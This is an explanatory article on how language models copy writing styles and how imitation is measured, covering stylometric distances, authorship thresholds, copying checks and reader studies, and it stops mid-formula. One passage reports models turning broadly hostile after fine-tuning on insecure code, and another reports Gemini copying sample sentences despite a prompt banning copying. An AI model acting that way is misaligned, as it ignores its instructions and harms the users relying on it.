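# How language models imitate writing styles and are steered toward balanced output

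## What style is and how a language model comes to copy it

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. It learns to do this from books, news, forum posts and other writing by many people, so it can continue a text in the manner of a novelist, a tax office or a particular columnist. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and the companies that build them use closely related methods to keep answers balanced on disputed questions. Imitation mostly concerns how a text reads, which is hard to change separately from what the text claims and which side it takes, the main concerns of balance. This causes much of the difficulty in both tasks.

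### Style, content and stance

A text's style is the set of regular choices of wording, syntax, rhythm and layout that could change without changing the content. *SCAR* (2024), a method for selecting training examples, uses a similar working definition, which covers function words, tone, sentence structure, punctuation and bullet points. Stance is the position a text takes on a question. An invented passage about a speed limit shows how each can change without the others.

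| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The council lowered the speed limit on Mill Road to 20 miles per hour in March. Police recorded nine crashes in the next six months, against fourteen in the six months before, and the average trip grew by 40 seconds. The council made the right decision. |
| Same content, new style | So Mill Road's been a 20 since March. Police logged nine crashes in the six months after, and it was fourteen in the six before. Trips take 40 seconds longer on average. Right call, council. |
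| Same style, new stance | The council lowered the speed limit on Mill Road to 20 miles per hour in March. Police recorded nine crashes in the next six months, against fourteen in the six months before, and the average trip grew by 40 seconds. The council made the wrong decision. |
| Same stance, different facts | The council lowered the speed limit on Mill Road to 20 miles per hour in March. Police recorded nine crashes in the next six months, against fourteen in the six months before, and none of the nine caused a serious injury. The council made the right decision. |

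The version with different facts omits the longer trips, the only fact that counted against the change, and adds a point in the change's favour. Even if every sentence in it is true, it has more slant than the original. Slant is a tilt toward one side through stance, selection, emphasis or wording.

Style and content are harder to separate in real texts. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether they can be separated at all, citing earlier work in which many measures of style meant to be independent of topic varied with it. Evidence from editing is also mixed. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which language models made writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. But a text can lose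 much of its detail and keep its overall meaning. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), models asked to improve a human-written text often remove references from it, so a request to change the style can also remove evidence.

### Why predicting text means predicting authors

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes

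p(next word | preceding text)

for every token in its vocabulary. During training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the real token would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the average of −log p over the real tokens, known as cross-entropy loss. Lower is better.

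The right probabilities depend on who is writing. After "the results were", a chemist and a football reporter go on differently. If *a* stands for a possible author, the best available prediction is a weighted average:

p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next word | text, a)

Training pushes a model toward approximating this sum, even though nobody programs it in, because the model makes smaller errors the closer it comes. The first factor, p(a | text), amounts to a guess about the author.

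*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements (set A), type B authors believe another (set B), and type O authors believe both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by a single author, whose type is not labeled. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, half of all statements come from set B, so a predictor that ignored authorship would always give the next statement a 50 percent chance of coming from that set. After five statements in a row from set A, however, the author is probably type A, because a type O author would produce that run only one time in 32. The chance that the next statement comes from set B therefore drops to 1 in 66.

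The trained network learned to distinguish author types. A simple classifier identified the author type of unseen articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. If each statement is one token, no method could do much better, because about one article in 48 comes from an O author whose first five statements all happen to fall on one side. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it generated type A statements 89 percent of the time.

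Real writers are much messier than this. Still, Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and a single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. That unit predicted whether ratings were positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, although the network saw no star ratings in training.

### One model for each author

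When a language model is trained on many writers, it is hard to tell what it has learned about any one of them. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem at Dartmouth College by training a separate small model for each of eight novelists: Austen, Baum, Dickens, Fitzgerald, Melville, Thompson, Twain and Wells. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but started from random weights, so each learned only from its own author's writing.

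For each author, the team held out one book at random and trained a model on 643,041 tokens from the author's other books until its loss fell to 3.0. That loss is about the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. They then measured every model's loss on the held-out books of all eight authors, and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. In every run, each model predicted its own author's held-out book better than the other authors' held-out books. Assigning each book to the model with the lowest loss identified the right author every time.

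One worry is that the models learned subject matter. A model trained on Oz books will find "Dorothy" unsurprising, and that says little about Baum's prose. Two further results speak to this. L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson both wrote Oz books, and their models still told the two apart, including on one book by each that was set elsewhere. The team also retrained the models on masked text:

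- with only content words left, the models learned reliable author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors;
- with only function words (*the*, *of*, *but*) left, for five;
- with every word replaced by its part of speech, for three.

The function-word result is the best evidence for style in the strict sense, because those words depend little on the topic. Performance dropped significantly in all three conditions, so part of the perfect score probably comes from content. The test, which covered eight English-language novelists, was also small and easy.

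A general model can do something similar from a single sample. Miralles-González and colleagues had a model rewrite passages in a neutral style. They then gave a second model the neutral and original versions of a sample passage, followed by the neutral version of a disputed passage, and measured the probability it assigned to the disputed passage's original wording. That probability tends to be higher when the two passages share an author. On a collection of English fan fiction, the method picked the right candidate 89 percent of the time with a model of 8 billion weights and 72 percent with one of 1 billion. The best competing method, a style embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts by one author lie close together), was right 76 percent of the time.

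### How a model of many voices gets a default style

A model that has completed only this first phase, called pre-training, is a base model. It continues documents, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct.

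Post-training concentrates the weight in the sum over authors on one author. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is the whole explanation or will still hold as post-training gets longer. A related and influential view is that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open models before and after post-training and found partial support for this view. What the models represented about a text stayed largely the same, but their answers to questions about it sometimes became considerably better or worse.

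The resulting assistant's default style is how it writes when nobody requests a style, and it still shows through when somebody does. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the output with what the human had actually written next. Their main collection contained 8,290 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and they counted how often 66 grammatical and rhetorical features defined by the linguist Douglas Biber appeared. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version differed most from the human writers.

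| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (human = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clause | *Smiling at the crowd*, she sat down | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | *That he lied* is obvious | 2.6 |
| Nominalization | *development*, *robustness* | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | *calm and orderly* | 1.9 |
| Agentless passive | The window was broken | about 0.5 |

Vocabulary diverged even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" turned up in 23 percent of its texts. A classifier using only the Biber features mistook just 4.2 percent of machine texts for human ones. (Similar classifiers did much worse on abstracts of scientific papers by an older model, so this is no universal detector.)

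Meta released Llama 3 both as a base model and after instruction tuning, so comparing the two can show where the style comes from. The base versions used most features at close to human rates, but the tuned versions did not. Larger models came no closer to human prose than smaller ones. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which covers English and Czech, also reports that base models generally match human style better, and adds that models differ too much for there to be a single "AI language". *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models with human writing in five settings, from conversation to news. All seven differed from human writing in every setting, and size did not determine which came closest.

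The default style has changed since GPT-4o. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, in chat, coding and essays. All nine used more rare word combinations than human text, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites". Most also strung more nouns together in chat. The human baseline for chat was film subtitles, a loose match, but the pattern also appeared when the models' sentences were compared with paraphrases made by machine-translating them into Japanese and back. In the Olmo family of open models, rare word combinations became more frequent from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model. The trend can reverse, though, as Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21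 comparisons.

Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards compression, because a correct answer earns the same score whether or not it is pleasant to read. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model increasingly used the shorter phrasing where the grammar allowed both a longer and a shorter one. With no limit on how far it could drift from its starting point, it dropped the optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time. The habit spread to other constructions with "that" but to only one of four unrelated ones. The experiment shows that such a mechanism can work, but not how much of the style of commercial models it explains.

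### Why a change of style can move the stance

There are several ways to change a model's default style. In-context prompting puts instructions or sample texts in the model's input without changing its weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of texts, which changes its weights. Adding a steering vector, which is a fixed direction, to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes text) can push the output toward some property.

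All of these can change more than the style, because writers who share a style tend to share other things. Suppose that 40 percent of the people in the training data who write about a pesticide ban support it, but 70 percent of those who do so in long, formal sentences. Asking a model trained only to predict text for long, formal sentences, without mentioning an opinion, then raises the chance of a text in favour from 40 to 70 percent. Post-training may make an assistant's position steadier than that, but the requested style still tends to shift it.

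Marks and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. They argue that the old names are evidence that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century, so the model adopts other features of that period too. Training a model to use a particular vocabulary could presumably change its opinions as well as its factual claims.

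Style can also affect slant by influencing which facts are included. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* headlines. The newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older base models, which the team attributes to their avoiding names, dates and measurements. The models differed in both age and tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. A paragraph without names and figures may sound more neutral, but it gives readers less information they can use to check its claims.

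Some of the spillover may be avoidable. Marks and colleagues also discuss models that became broadly hostile after training on insecure computer code. The same code no longer had that effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for it, because writing it was then a matter of following instructions and not a sign of bad character. A training prompt that openly asks for Victorian bird names might likewise keep the model from answering other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century.

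## How to judge whether an imitation succeeds

Someone who compares an imitation with a sample of the author's writing will notice striking habits, such as strings of exclamation marks, and may overlook the rest. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, supplements that impression with counts. Researchers use it mainly to find out who wrote disputed texts, so its central task is authorship verification: deciding from the writing alone whether two texts have the same author. By that standard, an imitation succeeds if a test that works well on human texts attributes it to the imitated author. But a model can also pass such a test by copying the author's sentences or by keeping to the author's usual subjects, so a careful assessment has six steps:

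1. Choose sample texts consistent enough to define a style.
2. Keep the topic of the imitation apart from the topics of the samples.
3. Compute a distance between the imitation and the samples.
4. Compare that distance with the distances between human texts.
5. Check the imitation for copied sentences.
6. Ask readers who do not know which text is which.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) carried out the first five steps with six widely used models and 100 Amazon product reviewers.

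### Choosing samples and topics

Some people's reviews differ from one another about as much as they differ from a stranger's, so an imitator has no consistent style to copy. Gupta and Ishihara therefore chose the 100 people whose own reviews were most alike and used each person's six most typical reviews. They selected these people from the 2,144 who had at least six reviews in a collection of 21,347, written by 3,227 people and averaging about 700 words each.

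This makes a failure easier to interpret, but the 100 are probably easier targets than most people. With five of the six models, imitations came significantly closer to an author whose reviews were more alike. How unusual the author's style was made no reliable difference. (Part of the consistency result may be built into the measurement, because the same distance defined both how consistent an author was and how well a model did.)

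Tests of style also need to control for topic, because a shared word such as "lens" may reflect the subject rather than the style. In the Amazon collection, nobody reviewed two products in the same category, and Gupta and Ishihara always requested a review in a category missing from the samples, so shared product vocabulary could not help the models much. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) instead held the content fixed. Models received a summary of a real text by the author being imitated, so that the remaining differences would be mostly stylistic. The researchers then used a separate measure of meaning to check that the models had kept to the summary.

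Without such controls, the results can look far better. In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) had models continue academic essays from the halfway point, and their verifier attributed up to 99.9 percent of the continuations to the original author. But they built the verifier from pairs of passages, the first and last 500 words of each essay, so two passages by the same author usually shared a subject. An essay and its continuation usually did too, so we can't tell from the 99.9 percent figure how much of the match was due to style.

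### Turning style into a distance

Burrows's Delta, which Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, count among the most influential measures in stylometry, compares how often two texts use common words. Most of these are function words, which any topic requires. For each word, the assessor takes its share of a text, subtracts the average share across a collection of texts and divides by the standard deviation. This gives a score z, and the distance between two texts is the average difference in z over the n words counted:

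Δ(T₁, T₂) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(T₁) − zᵢ(T₂)|

Suppose *but* makes up 0.6 percent of one text and 0.4 percent of another, while *the* makes up 6.0 and 5.8 percent. Both gaps are 0.2 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points for *but* and 0.5 for *the*, dividing each gap by its standard deviation gives 2 and 0.4. Delta over these two words is the average, 1.2. A small difference counts for more when most writers use the word at nearly the same rate. The assessor can also list the words that contributed most to the distance and look them up in the texts.

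Character-sequence methods count short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The run ", bu" captures a comma before *but*, and other runs capture word endings, spelling habits or repeated exclamation marks. Jemama and Kumar used the 10,000 most common runs of three to five characters. They weighted each run's frequency in a text by log(N/m), where N is the number of texts in the collection and m is the number that contain the run, so a run found in every text has a weight of zero. These methods need no grammar or word list, but they easily pick up topic as well as style, because some runs are topic words such as "lens".

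A style embedding represents a text as numbers. A neural network learns the features behind them from pairs of texts labelled as having the same author or different authors, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. Gupta and Ishihara compared six embeddings on human-written reviews and chose the one that separated authors best, a version of LUAR trained on Reddit posts.

The usual distance between two embeddings x and y is the cosine distance:

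d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 0, because the second list is the first one doubled and only the proportions matter. Jemama and Kumar found that cosine distance separated authors better than ordinary straight-line distance at every text length they tried. Accuracy still rose with length, from about 70 percent for texts under 50 words to about 90 percent for texts of 200 words or more.

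### Setting a threshold from human texts

A distance of 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart human texts are. Gupta and Ishihara measured 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people, and repeated this ten times with new random pairs. Two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, compared with 0.3713 for two reviews by different people. If one draws a pair of each kind at random, the two reviews by the same person are closer together about 96 percent of the time.

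The two ranges overlap, so any threshold will reject some genuine pairs and accept some strangers. One common solution is to choose the threshold τ that maximises Youden's J:

J(τ) = (share of same-author pairs below τ) − (share of different-author pairs below τ)

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for style embeddings this way. Jemama and Kumar label a pair "same author" if the share of known same-author pairs that are farther apart than it is larger than the share of known different-author pairs that are closer together. This is equivalent to setting a threshold at the distance where both kinds of error are equally common, though they describe it as working without one. Gupta and Ishihara chose 0.2648, the value that best separated their two groups. Neither rule depends on how serious each kind of error is, so an assessor who wants to avoid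 declaring success too early should pick a lower value.

### How six models did

For each text, Gupta and Ishihara gave a model three reviews by one person and asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words. They used a simple prompt, which told the model to learn the writing style, and a detailed one, which also mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone and forbade copying. Six models produced 2,400 texts in total, using two sets of samples and two prompts for each of 100 authors. The researchers cut these texts to the length of the human reviews and counted an imitation as successful if its distance to the samples was below 0.2648.

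| Source | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Exact sentence matches, simple / detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 / 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 / 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| Authors' own reviews | – | – | 58 |

Across both prompts, Gemini passed in 32.5 percent of cases, Claude in 2.5 percent and the other models in 0 to 1.5 percent. The human reviewers' own reviews would pass every time, because Gupta and Ishihara included only people whose reviews were all within the threshold of one another. The six reviews they used for each person were 0.1313 apart on average, so an imitation that barely passes is about twice as far from those reviews as they are from each other.

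Gemini's average distance was 0.3003, between the two human baselines. Claude's was 0.3770, about the distance between two strangers. The other four models averaged more than 0.44 under either prompt, so a review by a random other person would have been a closer match. The likely reason is the default style described in the previous section. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to identify which of seven sources (the six models and humans) a review came from, and accuracy was about 87 percent even with simple word counts. Some of that accuracy may come from typography, because the most useful features include *I've*, *don't* and *it's* twice each, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one.

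All six models date from around January 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. The detailed prompt helped some models slightly and made Grok considerably worse.

### Checking for copied sentences

The last column of the table changes how to interpret Gemini's lead, because it shows how often Gemini copied from its samples. Gupta and Ishihara counted the sentences in each imitation that were identical to a sentence in its samples. People also repeat themselves, so the researchers set a human baseline by comparing three of each author's reviews with the other three, and found 58 identical sentences. For Gemini they found 743 under the simple prompt and 690 under the detailed one, even though the detailed prompt banned copying. Gemini therefore copied between three and four sentences per review, while the human reviews had about one repeated sentence for every five reviews.

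Many other sentences were near copies. For example, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" became "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Gupta and Ishihara detected these with a Jaccard score, which divides the number of short sequences that two sentences share by the number that occur in either. The highest score, averaged over authors, was above 0.90 for Gemini and 0.33 for the authors' own reviews.

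Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's result. They did not delete the copied sentences and measure the distance again, which would have shown how much resemblance remained without them. Claude's 2.5 percent is much smaller but is better evidence of imitation, because its texts contained little copying.

A good imitation should still share some wording with the samples, because people have pet phrases and reusing them is part of their style. Claude and GPT 5.2 repeated far fewer sentences from the samples than the human authors did, so they may have missed this habit, and a strict ban on copying could make that worse. An assessor should compare the imitation's overlap with how much the author repeats, and be suspicious of large differences in either direction.

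Checking fine-tuned models for copying requires a wider search, because they may have trained on everything the author wrote. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) compared each output with the author's whole training corpus, using shared word sequences and the longest common sequence. It also compared a model's outputs for the same author with one another, which can reveal that the model keeps filling in one template. The style score was the average accuracy of six authorship classifiers. Averaging reduces the effect of any one classifier's quirks, but four of the six came from the method being tested.

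### When distance reflects something other than style

In LUAR's training data, as in most writing, people return to their favourite subjects, so a network can group an author's texts partly by subject. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) measured this effect in *STEB*, a collection of tests for style embeddings, on the version of LUAR that Gupta and Ishihara used. It scored 86.8 where topic could help and 61.1 where the texts in a pair shared no content, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Two embeddings designed to ignore content scored slightly higher on the pairs with no shared content, at 65.6 and 62.2, but lower where topic could help. The Amazon design removes the crudest form of this problem, but its 96 percent would probably not hold for emails in which a whole team discusses one project.

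Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, isolated the problem with English Bible translations, which say the same things in different words. They trained a classifier to tell two translations apart, using different passages from each. It was right 94.9 percent of the time when the test passages also differed between translations, but only 55.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance, when both translations supplied the same passages. A classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored 86.7 percent on that second test. Anyone planning to rely on a style measure can first run a similar check, using texts by different people about the same thing.

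Genre causes similar problems. Kiefer and colleagues built AVShift, a benchmark of more than 150,000 pairs of German texts from a fan fiction site where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a verifier misses same-author pairs or wrongly declares a match. Their best verifier, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.89 on reviews when trained on reviews, and about 0.2 lower when trained on stories or forum posts. When they plotted authors by more than 4,000 features of style, the points grouped mainly by genre, not by person. Training on a mixture of genres recovered much of the loss, and the score for pairs of one review and one forum post was 0.77. Without a verifier trained on mixed genres, it is safer to judge an imitated email against emails.

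A person's writing style also changes over time. In the site's 21-year archive, the score was 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. If half the pairs shared an author, always answering "same author" would score 0.67 despite being wrong half the time. Much of the decline came soon after the first year. Scores for stories and forum posts dropped by only about 0.08, but they were lower to begin with. Samples should therefore come from a short period. An imitation based on ten-year-old samples might match them well and still differ from how the person writes today.

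Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop for texts from 2023 to 2025, when AI writing tools were common. But they had no record of which texts involved AI, and fan fiction writers may use it less than others. Evidence is generally more limited for languages other than English. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), which covers three literary authors, reports that embeddings were only moderately to weakly sensitive to style.

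### Combining measures

Different measures also make different mistakes. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each measure could identify which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a reference text. In the easiest task, the wrong candidate differed from the reference in both author and kind of writing. In the next, only the author differed. In the hardest, a model wrote both candidates for the same request, but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

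| Measure | Different kind of writing | Different author only | Model-written, with or without a sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |

Every measure scored lowest on the last task, which is the closest to judging imitations. The quality of the imitations may partly explain this. If the model made little use of the sample, neither candidate was closer to the author, and no measure could have found the right answer.

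One word-overlap measure and StyleDistance had the same average accuracy but disagreed on 35 percent of the pairs that differed only in author, so combining them is worthwhile. A weighted vote of four measures that need little compute averaged 78 percent accuracy over the three tasks, against 73 percent for the best of the four alone. Adding such measures to GPT-4.1 brought no significant gain.

Language models have since become much better at identifying some authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed models a single genuine text with no other writing samples and no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 percent of short stories by authors it reported knowing well, but of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. A model may therefore be useful for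 judging imitations of a famous writer without being given samples. For an ordinary person, the assessor has to supply samples and should first test the model on genuine texts by that person and by others.

### Asking readers

Most imitations are for people to read, and readers may respond to things that no classifier measures. They also respond to labels that say whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same small story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people which of two versions better matched a named style, such as "noble" or "Cockney". People chose the AI version 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels, and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped, although the texts were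 identical in all three conditions.

Thirteen language models were even more sensitive to the labels. They chose the AI version in 49.4 percent of cases without labels, 29.8 percent with correct labels and 64.1 percent with swapped labels. Human and model judges should therefore see the texts unlabelled and in random order.

Judging an imitation takes more than one reader, because people often disagree about style. In a small test by Jangra and colleagues, annotators agreed 64 percent of the time when judging style and 78 percent when judging content. The wording of the question also affects the result. Asking "Which text is more likely to be by the person who wrote these samples?" measures resemblance, while asking "Which do you prefer?" may reward a text for being smoother than the author's own writing. Results also vary widely by author. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted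 Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), the share of style judgments favouring the AI version ranged from 18 to 98 percent across 30 authors, so an average can hide a failure with one of them.

Readers' judgments and classifier results can also differ on the same text. Gupta and Ishihara point out that an imitation that fails their threshold might still fool someone who reads it quickly and expects a message from the imitated author. Conversely, a text can pass because its function words and punctuation are right, even though a close friend of the author would notice at once that the jokes are wrong. A writer who wants help with drafts should give most weight to readers who know the author's work. The distance and the copying check matter more to a forensic examiner, who has to state how often the method is wrong.

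## Getting a model to write like a particular author

Someone who wants text in an author's style can name the author, describe the style, supply samples, or fine-tune a model on the author's works. The table lists these options in order of effort.

| Option | What the model receives | Cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the author | A name | Almost nothing | The training data held little by that author, or the chatbot refuses |
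| Describing the style | A list of traits | Time to study the author | The description fits many other writers too |
| Supplying samples | A few of the author's texts | A longer prompt | The default style shows through, or the model copies sentences |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of passages to train on | Tens to hundreds of dollars, plus a large body of text | There is too little text, or the model repeats passages from it |

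### Naming the author or describing the style

An author's name in a prompt works only if training has already connected it with the author's prose. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, created such a connection from scratch. They trained a small open model on 115,471 sentences by Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville, each preceded by a tag marking its author. Given only the tag for Dickens, the trained model could then generate a sentence in his style. A famous name presumably works in much the same way, except that the model learned the connection during its general training. The name of someone who has published little is more like a tag the model has never seen.

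Naming an author also leads a model to write about that author's subjects. In an informal review of the output, Rezaei and colleagues counted a mention of the Mississippi as a sign of Twain and a passage about parties as a sign of Austen. Both fit the writers, but they are subject matter rather than style in the strict sense.

A model can in principle imitate anyone from a description of their style, but good descriptions are hard to write. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), five doctoral students in English literature described the styles of 50 well-known authors. Their description of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie mentions Igbo phrases in italics followed by an English translation, which a model can act on. It also mentions strong women and themes of belonging, which would fit many novels. A description is probably more useful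 if a reader could check it against the text, for example if it gives the usual sentence length or explains how the author ends a scene. The experiment always combined the descriptions with samples, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions contribute by themselves.

### Supplying samples

For most people, samples are the practical choice, since anyone can paste a few old emails into a chatbot. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested this on 400 everyday authors: 150 people who wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. Six models received five randomly chosen samples by one author and had to write another of that author's texts in full from a summary. Each model produced more than 40,000 texts. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone, which shows how much the samples added.

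The researchers used four kinds of measure:

- an attribution classifier, which succeeded if the right author was among its five best guesses;
- an authorship verifier, which compared each imitation with the real text behind the summary;
- a statistical profile of each author's vocabulary and grammar, from which they calculated a distance;
- GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

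| Kind of text | Verifier: same author, summary only | Verifier: same author, five samples | Author in top five, summary only | Author in top five, five samples | GPTZero: human, five samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 84–88% | 87–93% | 0–31% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% | 27–29% | 56–62% | 14–54% |
| Reddit | 49–57% | 50–66% | 19% | 26–36% | 0–21% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 16–20% | 38–44% | 0–19% |

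I don't think the table shows that models can imitate news writing, although the usual summary of these results is that models can imitate structured writing, such as news and email, but struggle with informal writing.

The verifier accepted at least 93 percent of the news articles from models that had seen none of the journalist's writing, and samples of that writing raised the rate by only a few points. The verifier must therefore have relied mostly on the subject, which the summary supplied. Email is better evidence of imitation, because five samples roughly doubled the share of texts that the classifier traced to the right author. Samples had a similar effect on blog posts, but the verifier still rejected about four in five of them. Samples also brought the imitations' statistical profiles closer to the author's, although the author's real texts remained closest.

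Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the scores. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text worsened the results, and for emails the attribution rate fell from 69 to 36 percent. The researchers suspect that samples on one topic show too little of the author's range. Samples of about the right length raised attribution slightly in most cases but lowered the match with the statistical profile. When the models also received the opening of the real text, GPTZero classified more of their continuations as human (22 percent instead of 9 for blogs), which may be useful to someone who has already started a draft.

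A few varied samples of the same kind of writing are therefore a reasonable start. After that, effort is probably more useful for checking the result, particularly for copied sentences, which explained much of Gemini's lead in Gupta and Ishihara's test. *Catch Me If You Can?* used no human judges. Its models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

### Fine-tuning on an author's works

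Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Rezaei and colleagues compared the two methods on their five novelists. Full fine-tuning adjusted 1.4 billion weights and took up 44 gigabytes of storage, while LoRA trained 3.1 million weights and took up 12 gigabytes. LoRA mainly saved storage, since both methods took about five hours on a single graphics processor.

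Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Then they trained the model to turn each description back into the original passage. Because the description already contains most of the content, the model mainly learns the style.

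The median cost of training a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, was $81, with a range of $25 to $276. Training cost $25 per million tokens, and generating the text cost $3. The human writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. However, the $81 understates the cost of producing a book with a model, because it covers only raw text in short pieces, and someone still has to plan the book and select and edit the text.

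### What readers preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the models' imitations with those of trained writers. They recruited 28 people from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, who wrote three imitations of each of the 50 authors, each up to 450 words long. The writers and the prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) both received 20 excerpts by the author, the description of the style and a detailed outline of the content. The fine-tuned models received only the author's name and the outline.

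The same 28 experts and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the texts, though no expert judged their own work. None of the judges knew which texts were written by AI. To judge style, they saw the author's original passage with one human and one AI imitation, and chose the imitation closer to the original. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations.

The main results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 75 percent means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here the researchers divided the odds that readers choose the AI text by the odds that they choose the human text. Since readers had to choose one or the other, a share *p* of choices for the AI text gives

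OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

and therefore

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

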